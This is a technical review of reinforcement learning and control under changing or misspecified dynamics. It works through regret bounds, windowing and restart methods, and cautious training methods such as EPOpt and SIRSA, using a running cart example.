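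Σ over t of [ ρ*(t) − E r(t) ]

where r(t) is the learner's reward at step t and ρ*(t) is the best long-run average reward under the dynamics and rewards of step t, as if they stayed that way for ever.

No learner can keep this sum small if everything changes at every step, so the theorems bound it in terms of a variation budget, the total amount of change over the run. Cheung and colleagues take the largest change in expected reward across all states and actions at each step, then add these changes up over the run. They do the same for the transition probabilities, and B is the total of the two.

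*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that suits continuous systems better because it accounts for how far the dynamics move. For a linear model of the cart, raising b from 0.5 to 2.5 uses up a budget of 2, whether it happens in one jump or in 100 steps of 0.02. Returning b to 0.5 uses another 2.

### Windows, restarts and change detection

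A sliding window keeps the last W observations and drops the rest. Discounting reduces the influence of old observations gradually, by shrinking each observation's weight by a constant factor per step.

A learner that restarts discards all its data and begins learning again, often on a fixed schedule. If it restarts at the start of each of 100 equal intervals and the dynamics jump five times, the dynamics stay fixed within at least 95 of the intervals. In the rest, the learner may perform as badly as possible. Shorter intervals limit that loss but leave less time to learn between restarts.

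With change detection, the learner compares its predictions with what happens and restarts only if the errors are larger than noise would explain. Lowering the error threshold for restarting speeds up the response to a real change but causes more false alarms.

The cart shows the trade-off in choosing a window. Suppose it has run without noise at b = 0.5 for some time, and b jumps to 2.5 when the distance to the target is 1. The controller estimates b from each move, averages the last W estimates and sets k to the reciprocal of the average. The first command after the jump still uses k = 2, so the distance is multiplied by 1 − 2.5 · 2 = −4 for any window. With W = 1, the controller then uses only the new estimate and reaches the target on the next step. With W = 4, the average is (3 · 0.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1, so the next step multiplies the distance by −1.5, to 6 in size. As the average rises to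 1.5 and then 2, the distance falls to 4 and then 1, and the following step reaches the target.

| Window W | Peak distance after the jump | Sum of distances after the jump | Steps on which noise alone pushes the cart away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 6% |
| 8 | 14 | 56 | 4% |
| 16 | 95 | 540 | 0.2% |

A controller that knew b would have a sum of zero, so the third column is the dynamic regret measured in distance. The cart keeps moving away while the estimate is below half the true gain, which is the case until three-eighths of the data in the window comes from after the change. Because each of these steps multiplies the distance, the peak distance grows much faster than W.

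The last column shows a cart whose b stays at 0.5 but whose sensor noise makes each one-step estimate of b 0.4 too high or too low with equal chance. With W = 1, an estimate of 0.1 gives a factor of −4 and an estimate of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.44. Together, the two steps multiply the distance by about 1.8, so the cart tends to move away from the target although its dynamics have not changed. Longer windows average out the errors. A real sensor may be worse, because a fixed error in position produces a larger error in b when the command is small, as it is near the target.

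Change detection can combine the advantages of both. Suppose the controller uses W = 8 but discards the old estimates whenever the newest one differs from the average by more than 1. Noise alone can produce a difference of at most 0.8, while the jump produces at least 1.2. Discarding the old estimates lowers the peak without noise from 14 to 4. A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 would usually go undetected, but it would do less harm because the old gain would still bring the cart closer to its target.

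If b instead rises from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.02, the eight-step average never lags behind b by more than 0.09, and each command still removes at least 84 per cent of the distance. This drift uses the same variation budget as the jump that sent the cart out to 14, so a bound based on the budget has to allow for the jump, which is the worse case.

### How regret grows with time and change

A rough calculation explains the standard rates. Suppose W relevant observations reduce the loss to about 1/√W per step, or T/√W over T steps. Each change makes the estimates less accurate for W steps, which adds about B · W to the total loss. The two losses balance at W = (T/B)^(2/3), where the total is about B^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For bandits, where actions do not affect future states, this is the best possible rate, and a sliding window achieves it.

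In control problems, a plain window of recent data can fail badly. Cheung and colleagues start from UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that finds all the transition probabilities compatible with its data, picks the most favourable, and follows the best policy for them. Their counterexample has two states and dynamics that alternate between two versions. Under either version, the right action leads from one state to the other in a single step. But if the learner changes its policy in an unlucky pattern, it crosses only twice in a window of W steps. With W = 40, even the quickest crossing appears to take 11 steps when the data are averaged. The window has mixed the two sets of dynamics into a third that never existed, and a learner that plans with this mixture may stay in its current state.

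They fix this by accepting transition probabilities further from the data, by a margin η, so that the set includes models in which moving is easy. If even this wider set excludes the current dynamics, a substantial change must have happened within the window, and the budget limits how often that can happen. Over the run, the extra optimism adds about T · η to the regret and the remaining failures add about B · W/η. With the best η, these total about √(B · W · T). Balancing this against T/√W gives W = √(T/B) and regret of about B^(1/4) · T^(3/4). The full bound also grows with the number of states and actions, and with the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the best policy for the trip.

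This algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, requires the variation budget B to set W and η. If they are set without it, the bound grows in proportion to B + 1 instead of its fourth root. A second algorithm, BORL, achieves the fourth-root rate without being given the budget. It divides the run into blocks, tries a window and a margin in each, and treats the choice of pair as a bandit problem, with the block's total reward as feedback.

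### Restarting without knowing how much will change

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) uses change detection instead. Its method, MASTER, wraps around a base algorithm that learns well when the dynamics barely change and produces an optimistic estimate of the available reward. MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on.

1. Within a block, it starts fresh copies of the base algorithm at random, with many different lengths. In a block of 1,024 steps, for example, it has 64 opportunities to start a 16-step copy and, in a typical setting, takes each with probability 1/8.
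2. The shortest copy running at any moment chooses the action, while longer ones pause.
3. One test checks whether a finished copy earned much more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If so, the environment has improved in a way that the older copies missed.
4. Another test checks whether rewards across the block fall far short of the optimistic estimates, which suggests that conditions have become worse.
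5. If either test fires, MASTER discards what it has learned and returns to the shortest block. Otherwise, the next block is twice as long.

*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) explains that a learner without prior knowledge cannot identify exactly when the base algorithm's guarantee stops holding. The tests therefore detect indirect signs that it has.

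The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. L is the number of stretches with constant dynamics, so ten jumps give L = 11. The last column assumes a million steps and a total change of 10.

| Algorithm | Must know the amount of change? | Regret grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWUCRL2-CW | yes | (B + 1)^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 58,000 |
| BORL | no | (B + 1)^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 58,000 |
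| MASTER | no | the smaller of √(L · T) and B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T | 3,300 for ten jumps, 23,000 for steady drift |

These rates imply a vanishing loss per step only if change becomes rarer or smaller over time. If the dynamics keep changing at a constant rate v per step, then B = v · T, and MASTER's bound for drift settles at about v^(1/3) per step. MASTER is also not known to be optimal for all control problems. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) adapts MASTER to tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal, but even the adapted version falls short of the optimal rate.

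Constants matter a great deal for the tests. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, give the thresholds explicitly. The test for worse conditions fires only if the average shortfall over t steps reaches at least

18 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln T / √t

For t = T = 1,000,000, this threshold is about 5.2, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The other test's threshold is even higher. With these constants, neither test can fire in a run of a million steps, which is five and a half hours at 50 commands a second. The first test can fire only after about 80 million steps, or 18 days. MASTER's guarantee therefore describes very long runs, and a detector for a robot needs a much lower threshold, which someone has to set by other means.

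### A confident belief after a jump

A Bayesian controller that assumes b is fixed gives every past estimate equal weight, however old. Suppose it has collected 100 estimates around 0.5, each with noise of standard deviation 0.4. Its belief is then centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If b jumps to 2.5, the true value is 50 standard deviations from that centre. The centre then needs 60 new estimates to reach 1.25, the point at which the cart stops moving away. Meanwhile the belief keeps narrowing, because its width depends only on the number of observations when the controller assumes a fixed b and a known noise level.

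*Dual Online Stein Variational Inference for Control and Dynamics* (Barcelos, Lambert and colleagues, 2021) notes in an appendix that after an abrupt change, such as picking up a load, the existing belief acts as a poorly specified prior. The belief can still converge on the new value if it gives that value some probability, but the more concentrated it is, the longer this takes. A controller can therefore start with a good prior and, by learning, end up with a bad one when the dynamics change.

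Barcelos and colleagues' own controller represents its belief as a set of candidate values and smooths them into a continuous distribution, which stops the belief from becoming arbitrarily narrow. They mention that changing the relative weights of new data and the old belief could speed up adaptation, but they leave this out to avoid extra settings. They expect the controller to collect dozens of observations before the environment changes much. In one simulation, a robot's mass jumped from 2 to 3 kg while it was moving between obstacles. A controller with a fixed model crashed in about a third of 20 runs, while the adaptive one avoided collisions. The change was fairly small, and the new mass was still close to the old belief.

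A standard way to keep a belief open is to assume that b itself wanders. Before each observation, the controller adds a variance q to its belief, and the observation then narrows it again. The two effects eventually balance, and each new estimate receives a constant weight w that satisfies

w² / (1 − w) = q / r

where r is the variance of the noise. On the cart r is 0.16. Assuming that b typically moves by about 0.12 per step gives w = 1/4, so each older estimate counts three-quarters as much as the one after it. This is discounting, with the rate of forgetting derived from an assumed rate of change. After the jump to 2.5, the cart peaks at 6, as it did with a four-step window.

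A controller can also assume rare jumps instead of steady drift. Suppose it assigns nearly all its probability to b having been 0.5, but at each step allows a 1 per cent probability of a jump to any value between 0 and 3. A single estimate of 2.5 then makes the odds about 800 to one in favour of a jump, and the cart peaks at 4. Both controllers have a prior over change as well as over b, and this prior can be wrong too. If the assumed rate of change is too low, the controller reacts late, and if it is too high, the controller responds to noise.

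### Transformers that imitate a restarting algorithm

A network with fixed weights can also forget, if it has been trained to use its history. Chen and colleagues study a transformer, a type of network that can read the whole history at each step. It learns by imitation from N recorded runs of T steps, with an expert algorithm supplying the correct action at each step. The expert is a base algorithm combined with MASTER.

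Chen and colleagues bound the transformer's dynamic regret by the expert's regret plus errors from limited training data and network size. If N is at least of order T³ · log T and the imitation error is at most 1/T³, these extra errors are small enough for the transformer to match the expert's near-optimal rate.

The result about network size comes from an explicit construction of the network's weights. Part of the network masks the history in the way MASTER schedules its copies, while other parts run the tests and blank the memory when a test fires. The construction assumes that a transformer can imitate the base algorithm. For simplicity, it also uses a modified transformer with duplicated inputs, and the extension to the standard kind is only outlined. The result about training data applies to the network that best fits the expert's actions, and does not show that training by gradient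 descent finds this network.

For T = 200, with unknown constants set to one, the sufficient conditions require about 42 million training runs and a layer of about 12 billion units. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models readily reach the necessary scale, but these figures make that doubtful. Their experiments suggest that a much smaller network may be enough in practice.

Those experiments tested a 16-layer transformer on bandits with ten actions. In the harder setting, rewards followed a cosine wave, so the best action became the worst and then the best again. Training covered cycles of 200, 100, 67 and 50 steps, with 100,000 samples for each. The transformer beat the expert algorithms on an unseen cycle of 56 steps, but lost its advantage on a cycle of 40 steps, which was faster than any in training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data's limited coverage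 of fast changes. The transformer's prior over rates of change seems to matter, much as a prior over friction would.

The theorem is further limited for robots because it measures change only in the rewards and compares the learner with the highest reward available in any state. This makes sense for a bandit but ignores the time a machine needs to move between states. The theorem also does not cover a controller that learns by trial and error across simulated dynamics, with no expert to copy. The later experiments on controllers with long memory address whether such training produces sensible forgetting.

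### Learning a model of drifting dynamics

Iten and colleagues extend windows and restarts to continuous control. Their learner works in episodes, and the theorem assumes that the dynamics change only between them. After each episode the learner does three things:

1. It adds the new data to a buffer and removes old data. One version keeps the last w episodes, and the other empties the buffer every H episodes.
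2. It fits a Gaussian process to the remaining data. This is a statistical model that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted return plus a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain.

With fixed dynamics, the model's error is, with high probability, at most a certain multiple of its uncertainty. Iten and colleagues show that changing dynamics add to this bound a term proportional to the total change over the episodes in the buffer. The model's uncertainty does not include this term, because it depends on the amount of nearby data and not on its age. A model full of old data can therefore be wrong while its uncertainty is low, like the belief about b, and the exploration bonus does little to make the learner test it.

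For N episodes, a buffer of p episodes and total change P, the dynamic regret grows as

N/√p + p^(3/2) · P

apart from logarithms and factors for the length of an episode and the complexity of the dynamics. A longer buffer reduces the first term and increases the second. They balance at p = √(N/P), which gives P^(1/4) · N^(3/4), the same powers as in the bound for SWUCRL2-CW. If the dynamics change at a steady rate, cutting that rate to one-sixteenth allows a buffer four times as long and halves the loss per episode. The theorem requires bounded rewards, Gaussian noise, and dynamics that are smooth in a sense fixed by the chosen model.

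The experiments follow the theory only loosely. For larger tasks, Iten and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They gradually weakened the actuators in simulated tasks ranging from a pendulum to a humanoid. A baseline that kept all its data performed about as well as the new methods before the change, but accumulated much more regret afterwards. They also tested a radio-controlled car that had to slide into a parking position. Its maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14. By episode 30, the version with resets could still park the car, but the baseline could not.

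These results support deleting old data when actuators weaken permanently. They do not show how to choose the buffer length in advance, since Iten and colleagues tuned it for each task, from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker. The neural-network learners also periodically moved their weights partway towards random values, so deletion may not explain the whole improvement. Abrupt and cyclic changes remain for future work.

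### Where the guarantees stop

Cheung and colleagues assume a finite number of states, and their bound grows with that number. Dividing each of 12 joint positions into ten values already gives a trillion states. Iten and colleagues avoid this by assuming smoothness instead, but that assumption fits poorly when a foot strikes the ground or a gear breaks.

A variation budget also assumes that the machine's dynamics change independently of what the controller does. This assumption fails if, for example, a motor overheats because the controller drives it too hard. Cheung and colleagues assume a finite diameter, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out damage that the machine cannot recover from. Iten and colleagues reset the system at the start of each episode, which on a real robot may require someone to pick it up.

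These theorems limit the total loss, and when rewards are bounded, one terrible step adds little to that total. A regret of 23,000 over a million steps is 2.3 per cent of the largest possible reward, but it allows 2,300 falls if each fall loses ten steps' worth of reward. For the cart, the largest distance from the target may matter more than the total loss. If the track ends 10 units from the target, the cart stays on the track after the jump with a window of four steps but runs off the end with a window of eight.

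## Experiments on controllers trained to be cautious

A controller can earn a high average return and still run off the end of its track on one machine in ten, because good results on the other nine offset the failure. Cautious training gives the bad cases more influence, which in theory protects against a prior with the wrong weights. It offers no guarantee for a machine the prior leaves out. In experiments, the controllers that coped best with false information about the machine were those that also corrected it from observation.

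### Averaging over the worst cases

Suppose two policies run on eight simulated robots that are equally likely under the prior. Policy A earns 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Policy B earns 6 on every robot. Training for the average return favours A, whose mean is 6.6.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst fraction α of the cases. If R is the return and y is the value that R falls below with probability α, then

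CVaR at level α = E[ R | R ≤ y ]

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary average, and an α close to zero gives the worst case. At α = 0.75, policy A scores 5.7, which is already lower than B's score. At α = 0.25, the score is the average over the two worst robots, so A scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and B scores 6.

CVaR is also relevant to wrong priors because it equals the lowest average return that can result from changing the probabilities of the cases, provided that no case becomes more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.25, each robot's probability can rise from 1/8 to at most 1/2. A's average return is lowest when its two worst robots each have probability 1/2, which again gives 2. A policy's average return therefore cannot fall below its CVaR at 0.25 if the prior understates no case's probability by more than a factor of four. A case with probability zero stays at zero however large the factor, so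 this guarantee does not cover parameters outside the prior's range.

On the cart, a prior with 99 per cent on b = 0.5 and 1 per cent on b = 1.5 led to a gain of 1.89, which made the cart with b = 1.5 diverge. If the designer instead minimises the average squared distance over the worst 5 per cent of cases, b = 1.5 receives a fifth of the weight and the best gain is 1.08. Each step then multiplies the distance by 0.46 at b = 0.5 and by −0.62 at b = 1.5, so both carts reach the target. A cart with b = 2.5 still diverges, because each step multiplies its distance by −1.69.

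### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied this objective to neural-network controllers. Their algorithm adds one step to domain randomisation:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the prior and run the policy once with each.
2. Rank the 240 runs by return and keep the worst fraction α.
3. Update the policy to increase the return on the runs that remain.

With α = 0.1, the policy learns from only the 24 worst runs in each round. Doing this from the start made learning unstable, because the policy also needs good runs to discover what works. The researchers therefore trained on every run for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst runs for the last 100. Each simulator gets a single run, so an unlucky start can put a run among the worst even if the simulator's parameters are easy.

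The main test used a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. A return above about 2,500 means the hopper hops to the end of the episode without falling. The table shows results over a grid of test parameters.

| Training | Mean | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, mean parameters | 1710 | 1323 | 414 | 352 |
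| Randomised, α = 1 (plain average) | 3224 | 3461 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Randomised, α = 0.5 | 3122 | 3430 | 1196 | 984 |
| Randomised, α = 0.1 | 3063 | 3286 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Randomised, α = 0.05 | 2889 | 2939 | 2633 | 1662 |

Most of the improvement in the mean came from randomisation alone. Adding caution at α = 0.1 lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Under plain averaging the 25th percentile was 1928, so over a quarter of the tests ended badly, compared with fewer than a tenth at α = 0.1. The worst twentieth of tests remained well below 2,500 at every setting. Mild caution (α = 0.5) produced slightly worse low percentiles than no caution.

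Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested the cautious policy on a variation left out of training. They fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Preparing for bad friction and damping evidently left some margin for a wrong mass, much as the wider design for the cart also coped with a delay. We can't infer from this test how much margin remains for a different omission, such as a dead motor.

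Caution was not enough when the prior was badly wrong. In another experiment, the true mass and friction were far from the values that were likely under the prior. After each episode on the target system, the algorithm reweighted candidate parameters by how well they fit the new data, then retrained the policy in simulation. The hopper could stay upright after five episodes and had a good policy after 11, while learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000. The target was itself a simulator from the same family, so some setting of mass and friction could match it exactly. The researchers also had to draw candidates evenly from the whole parameter space, because draws from the prior would rarely have included the true values.

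### Why a wide uncertainty set makes a controller timid

Widening the uncertainty set covers more machines, but a controller designed for the worst machine in the set must control every machine as if it might be that one. On the cart, widening the range to [0.5, 10] reduced the guaranteed progress to 10 per cent per step.

*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that holds a peg of unknown size and can push it into either of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther box accepts pegs of any size. An arm that prepares for the largest peg reaches for the farther box even when its peg is small, so it takes longer than necessary.

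Heavy caution can also stop a controller from learning. When Xie and colleagues trained their own version of EPOpt on this task over the full range of parameters, its average score was 94 at α = 1, 75 at α = 0.75, 18 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 0.25. The zero more likely reflects a lack of reward during training than cautious behavior alone, because a cautious arm would still succeed at the farther box. The arm may earn nothing until the peg is in a box. At α = 0.25, EPOpt trains on only the worst quarter of the runs, and if those all earn nothing, they contain no information about which actions are better.

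### Shrinking the uncertainty set during a run

Xie and colleagues propose SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation), a method that makes the controller cautious only about what it cannot find out. SIRSA represents the uncertainty set as a centre and a width for each parameter. The controller receives an initial set and updates it at every step of the run.

Four neural networks update the parameter set. Each predicts the true parameters from the current set and the latest transition. The mean of the four predictions becomes the set's new centre and their standard deviation becomes its new width, so the set shrinks when the predictions agree. The networks learn by minimising the squared error of their predictions on simulators whose true parameters are known.

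The policy takes both the robot's state and the current set as inputs, so that a single network can act boldly when the set is narrow and carefully when it is wide. To train it, the researchers first train a critic, a network that estimates the future return of an action for given parameters. For each policy update they then

1. draw 50 parameter values from the set,
2. use the critic to estimate how well the policy's action would do under each, and
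3. adjust the policy to raise the average of the lowest fraction α of these estimates.

As in EPOpt, ordinary training comes first. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it took 2.5 million of the 3 million training iterations.

### Parameters that a run cannot reveal

Some parameters are harder to identify from motion than others. Xie and colleagues call a parameter value non-identifiable if another value would produce the same distribution of histories under the policy in use. A few steps are enough to measure the strength of the arm's movements, but the only way to determine the peg's size is to try a box, and a run leaves time for only one attempt.

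One experiment compared two kinds of uncertainty, using a point that has to travel around an obstacle to a goal. The reward favours a path close to the obstacle but penalises touching it. In one version, the point's speed is unknown, and a single step reveals it. In the other, the obstacle's size is unknown, and the point can learn it only by touching the obstacle. The researchers compared plain system identification, which updates the set of possible values but trains for average performance, with Set-EPOpt, a cautious policy that receives the initial set and never updates it. System identification had the better worst-case performance when the speed was unknown, and Set-EPOpt did when the size was unknown.

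The controllers' paths explain these results. The identifying policy tended to pass too close to the obstacle and hit it. Set-EPOpt always steered wide enough to clear the largest obstacle the set allowed. SIRSA took a path between these two, and in one run it touched the obstacle before correcting its course.

SIRSA may underestimate uncertainty here because it measures uncertainty by how much four networks disagree. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of all the parameter values that fit its data. If the motion does not reveal the obstacle's size, four perfectly trained networks would all predict the centre of the supplied set, and the set would shrink to a point although the size was still unknown. In practice the networks are imperfect and still disagree somewhat, but the width of the resulting set measures how much their training left undecided, which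 can be much smaller than the real uncertainty about the machine.

### How much of the benefit came from caution

Across four tasks, Xie and colleagues drew 50 machines from each of 20 new uncertainty sets and recorded the lowest return in each set. Among the methods without access to the true parameters, SIRSA had the highest average worst-case return. On peg insertion it scored 83, compared with 74 for plain system identification, 71 for Set-EPOpt and 45 for a policy ensemble. The policy ensemble draws five parameter values from the initial set and mixes the actions that a parameter-conditioned policy would choose for each.

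The appendix gives SIRSA's worst-case return for each α.

| Task | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point and obstacle, size and speed unknown | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Peg insertion | 81 | 83 | 76 | 74 |
| Minitaur, a four-legged robot | 169 | 167 | 150 | 188 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3742 | 4126 | 3583 | 4146 |

Caution improved the worst case on the point and peg tasks, where an important parameter is hard to identify, but the gains were only about 1.5 times the combined standard error. On the two running robots, the best setting was α = 1, which means no caution. SIRSA's main score on Half-Cheetah, like Set-EPOpt's, therefore comes from a policy that maximises the plain average over its set.

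SIRSA's advantage over plain system identification on Half-Cheetah, 4146 against 3774, therefore has no obvious cause. Both methods update the set, and at α = 1 neither is cautious. SIRSA still averages over 50 sampled parameter values in each late update, which may make training steadier. Chance may also have contributed, since the standard error of the identification score is 318 over ten training runs. The researchers also ran each CVaR method with four values of α and reported the best result, while plain identification had a single setting.

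A test on the full range of Half-Cheetah parameters weakens the case against wide sets. EPOpt, which was trained for this range, averaged 1516. Set-EPOpt averaged 3360 when it received the same range as its set, and SIRSA averaged 4281. If the width of the range alone explained EPOpt's low score, Set-EPOpt should have scored as low. Training on many narrower sets seems to have made the task easier to learn.

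### When the supplied set is wrong

Xie and colleagues then gave the controllers sets that did not contain the true machine. Each of the machine's parameters lay between 1.25 and 2 set-widths from the centre of its set, in all combinations of too high and too low. All methods did worse as the distance grew, but SIRSA and plain system identification lost performance more slowly than the policy ensemble and the cautious policies that never update their set. The paper shows this comparison only as a graph.

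The two methods that held up better both use observations to correct the set, and one of them is not cautious, so correction probably explains their better results. Unlike an exact Bayesian, SIRSA's networks can leave the supplied set, because their predictions can take any value and the latest transition can outweigh the set. But training did little to encourage this, because the sets supplied during training contained the true parameters.

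The test covers a wrong prior only in a narrow sense. A machine two widths from the centre of a small set can still lie inside the much larger range on which the networks trained. The controller then has false information about where its machine lies in that range, which is a milder problem than controlling a machine unlike any in training. The test also includes no structural change.

### When the parameters keep changing

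To test non-stationary dynamics, the researchers drew new Half-Cheetah parameters from the initial set every 50 steps of a 500-step run. The parameters were the robot's mass, its joint friction and the probability that one joint would ignore a command. The table compares average returns with those from the earlier test, in which parameters stayed fixed. The margins are standard errors over ten training runs.

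| Method | Fixed parameters | Redrawn every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SIRSA | 4872 ± 74 | 4913 ± 65 |
| Policy ensemble | 4714 ± 38 | 4698 ± 31 |
| Oracle | 4851 ± 38 | 4580 ± 63 |
| Set-EPOpt | 4477 ± 231 | 4336 ± 247 |
| Plain system identification | 4393 ± 260 | 4277 ± 341 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that adjusting caution to the set is a reasonable way to handle changing dynamics, but the table gives limited support for this. They do not state which α produced SIRSA's result, and its best setting elsewhere on this robot was α = 1. The policy ensemble, which came second, does not adapt, since it keeps the five parameter values chosen at the start.

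Adaptation mattered little partly because every new set of parameters came from the initial uncertainty set. A policy that worked across the whole set would also work after every change. Similarly, the cart with a fixed gain of 1 stays stable however often b changes within [0.5, 1.5]. A jump to b = 2.5 would be a harder test, but the experiments never combined a wrong initial set with changing parameters, so they do not show how SIRSA would respond to one.

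The oracle's result is puzzling because it received the true parameters as input and still did worse than two methods that lacked them. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains this or specifies whether the oracle's input changed along with the robot. If the input stayed at its initial value, it was wrong for nine-tenths of each run. If the input did change, the oracle faced a situation it had not been trained for, since its parameters stayed constant throughout each training run, whereas SIRSA's policy was trained with a set that changed from step to step. Changing gait abruptly in mid-stride could also hurt performance more than using a compromise gait that suits all the parameters reasonably well. The oracle's drop of 271 from the fixed test, the largest in the table, is consistent with any of these explanations.

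An oracle of this kind is also a trained network, and its training can be imperfect even though it knows the parameters. On Minitaur with fixed parameters, its worst-case score was 172, below SIRSA's 188. Beating an oracle may therefore mean only that the oracle was poorly trained, and the gap between a controller and an oracle only roughly measures how much the controller could gain by identifying the parameters better.

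SIRSA also needs the true parameters of every training environment, for both the networks and the critic. These are easy to get in a simulator, but needing them means the method can identify only the quantities that someone listed as parameters.

### Planning with caution and a belief

A controller that plans only for the worst member of an uncertainty set also has no reason to look for evidence unless that evidence rules some values out completely. Suppose the set contains ten friction values and a short test slide makes one of them 99 per cent likely. The other nine are still possible, so the worst case has not changed and the controller gains nothing from the test.

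*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP). The method searches a tree of sampled futures and treats the planner's belief about which model is correct as part of the state, so a plan can account for what each action will reveal. Its objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over that belief. Because CVaR depends on probabilities, evidence that makes a bad case less likely improves the score, which gives a cautious planner a reason to gather information.

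In a simulated patient-treatment problem with an inaccurate prior, changing α let RAMCP choose plans that were more robust to the error. This follows from the reweighting property of CVaR, but the user must choose α, and a good choice depends on how wrong the prior is, which the user does not know. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) similarly applies a risk measure to planning with a belief, so that one objective covers both unknown dynamics and chance events.

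Few later studies address this form of planning. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) cites only two recent studies of robustness in planners that search while they act. One is RAMCP, which it criticises for requiring the uncertainty to have a specific parametric form. If the real dynamics do not fit that form, reweighting the belief cannot include them. The other, a 2024 method called UA-MCTS, uses the model's estimated error to guide its search. It performed well in problems without randomness, but it does not extend easily to problems with randomness and has no formal guarantee of robustness.

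### Learning to recognise an unfamiliar situation

CVaR guards against errors in the weights of a single prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the possibility that no single prior is reliable. It distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not.

Suppose a player has to draw a marble from one of two boxes. The first box pays zero on average. The second contains blue marbles, and nobody has revealed what a blue marble pays. A Bayesian player might assume that −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely and would then be indifferent between the boxes. An ambiguity-averse player considers several priors and values each box by the least favourable:

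value of a choice = min over candidate priors p of E under p [ reward ]

Under one candidate prior, most blue marbles lose money, so this player takes the first box. As the player sees more blue marbles and their payoffs, the candidate priors move closer together and the player becomes less cautious. A controller with this rule would be careful on an unfamiliar floor, and less so as it learned how the floor behaves.

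Ordinary training on a single prior does not produce cautious behaviour, because a Bayes-optimal agent acts as if its prior were correct. Grau-Moya and colleagues produce it using disagreement between networks. They first train several agents separately on the same situations. The agents all approach the same optimal solution, so their estimates of each action's value agree in those situations. The estimates usually differ in unfamiliar situations, where training has not fixed the agents' outputs.

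Another network, the top policy, takes these value estimates as input and chooses the action. The researchers train it on the familiar situations and some unfamiliar ones, while keeping the other agents fixed. It learns to be cautious when the agents disagree if disagreement went with low rewards in training, and bold if it went with high rewards. Its caution therefore depends on which unfamiliar situations are used in training. The top policy should not observe the situation directly, because it could then memorise the training examples and ignore the disagreement, leaving it no basis for choosing an action in a new situation.

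Grau-Moya and colleagues report that agents trained in this way became sensitive to ambiguity in basic decision-making tasks. The agents were not robots, and two assumptions need testing before the method could protect one. First, the agents must disagree when the dynamics are unfamiliar, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Second, the right response to disagreement must be the same in deployment as in training. For example, slowing down is sensible for a wheeled robot on ice but may topple a bicycle.

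### Preparing for several sizes of shift

A designer who does not know how wide the uncertainty set should be can train policies for several widths and choose among them after deployment. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of this called DiAMetR. It trains several recurrent policies that adapt through memory, each for a different size ε of shift in the task distribution.

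For a given ε, the policy trains against an adversary that shifts the task distribution towards tasks on which the policy performs badly. The shifted distribution must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the original. If the test tasks already occur in training, the adversary only needs to reweight the existing tasks. To go beyond the training range, the researchers fit a generative model to data from the training tasks and let the adversary search that model for new ones. The aim is a policy that explores and adapts more widely, unlike the overly cautious policies that worst-case training usually produces.

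After deployment, choosing a policy becomes a bandit problem in which each trial of a policy on a task is one decision. Thompson sampling gradually settles on the policy with the highest reward, and the experiments gave it 250 trials.

Ajay and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the agent has to find an unknown goal. The best exploration policy visits each goal in proportion to the square root of its probability. Suppose there are 100 goals, and ten of them account for 99 per cent of training tasks. At test time, the other 90 account for 11 per cent of tasks instead of 1 per cent. A policy prepared for this shift needs 38 attempts on average to find the goal, compared with 54 for a policy prepared for no shift and 49 for one prepared for a shift five times as large. If the other 90 goals never occurred in training, a policy prepared for no shift would never visit them, and its expected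 number of attempts would be infinite. Training for several closely spaced shift sizes limits the extra attempts caused by preparing for the wrong size, because one of them will be close to the real shift.

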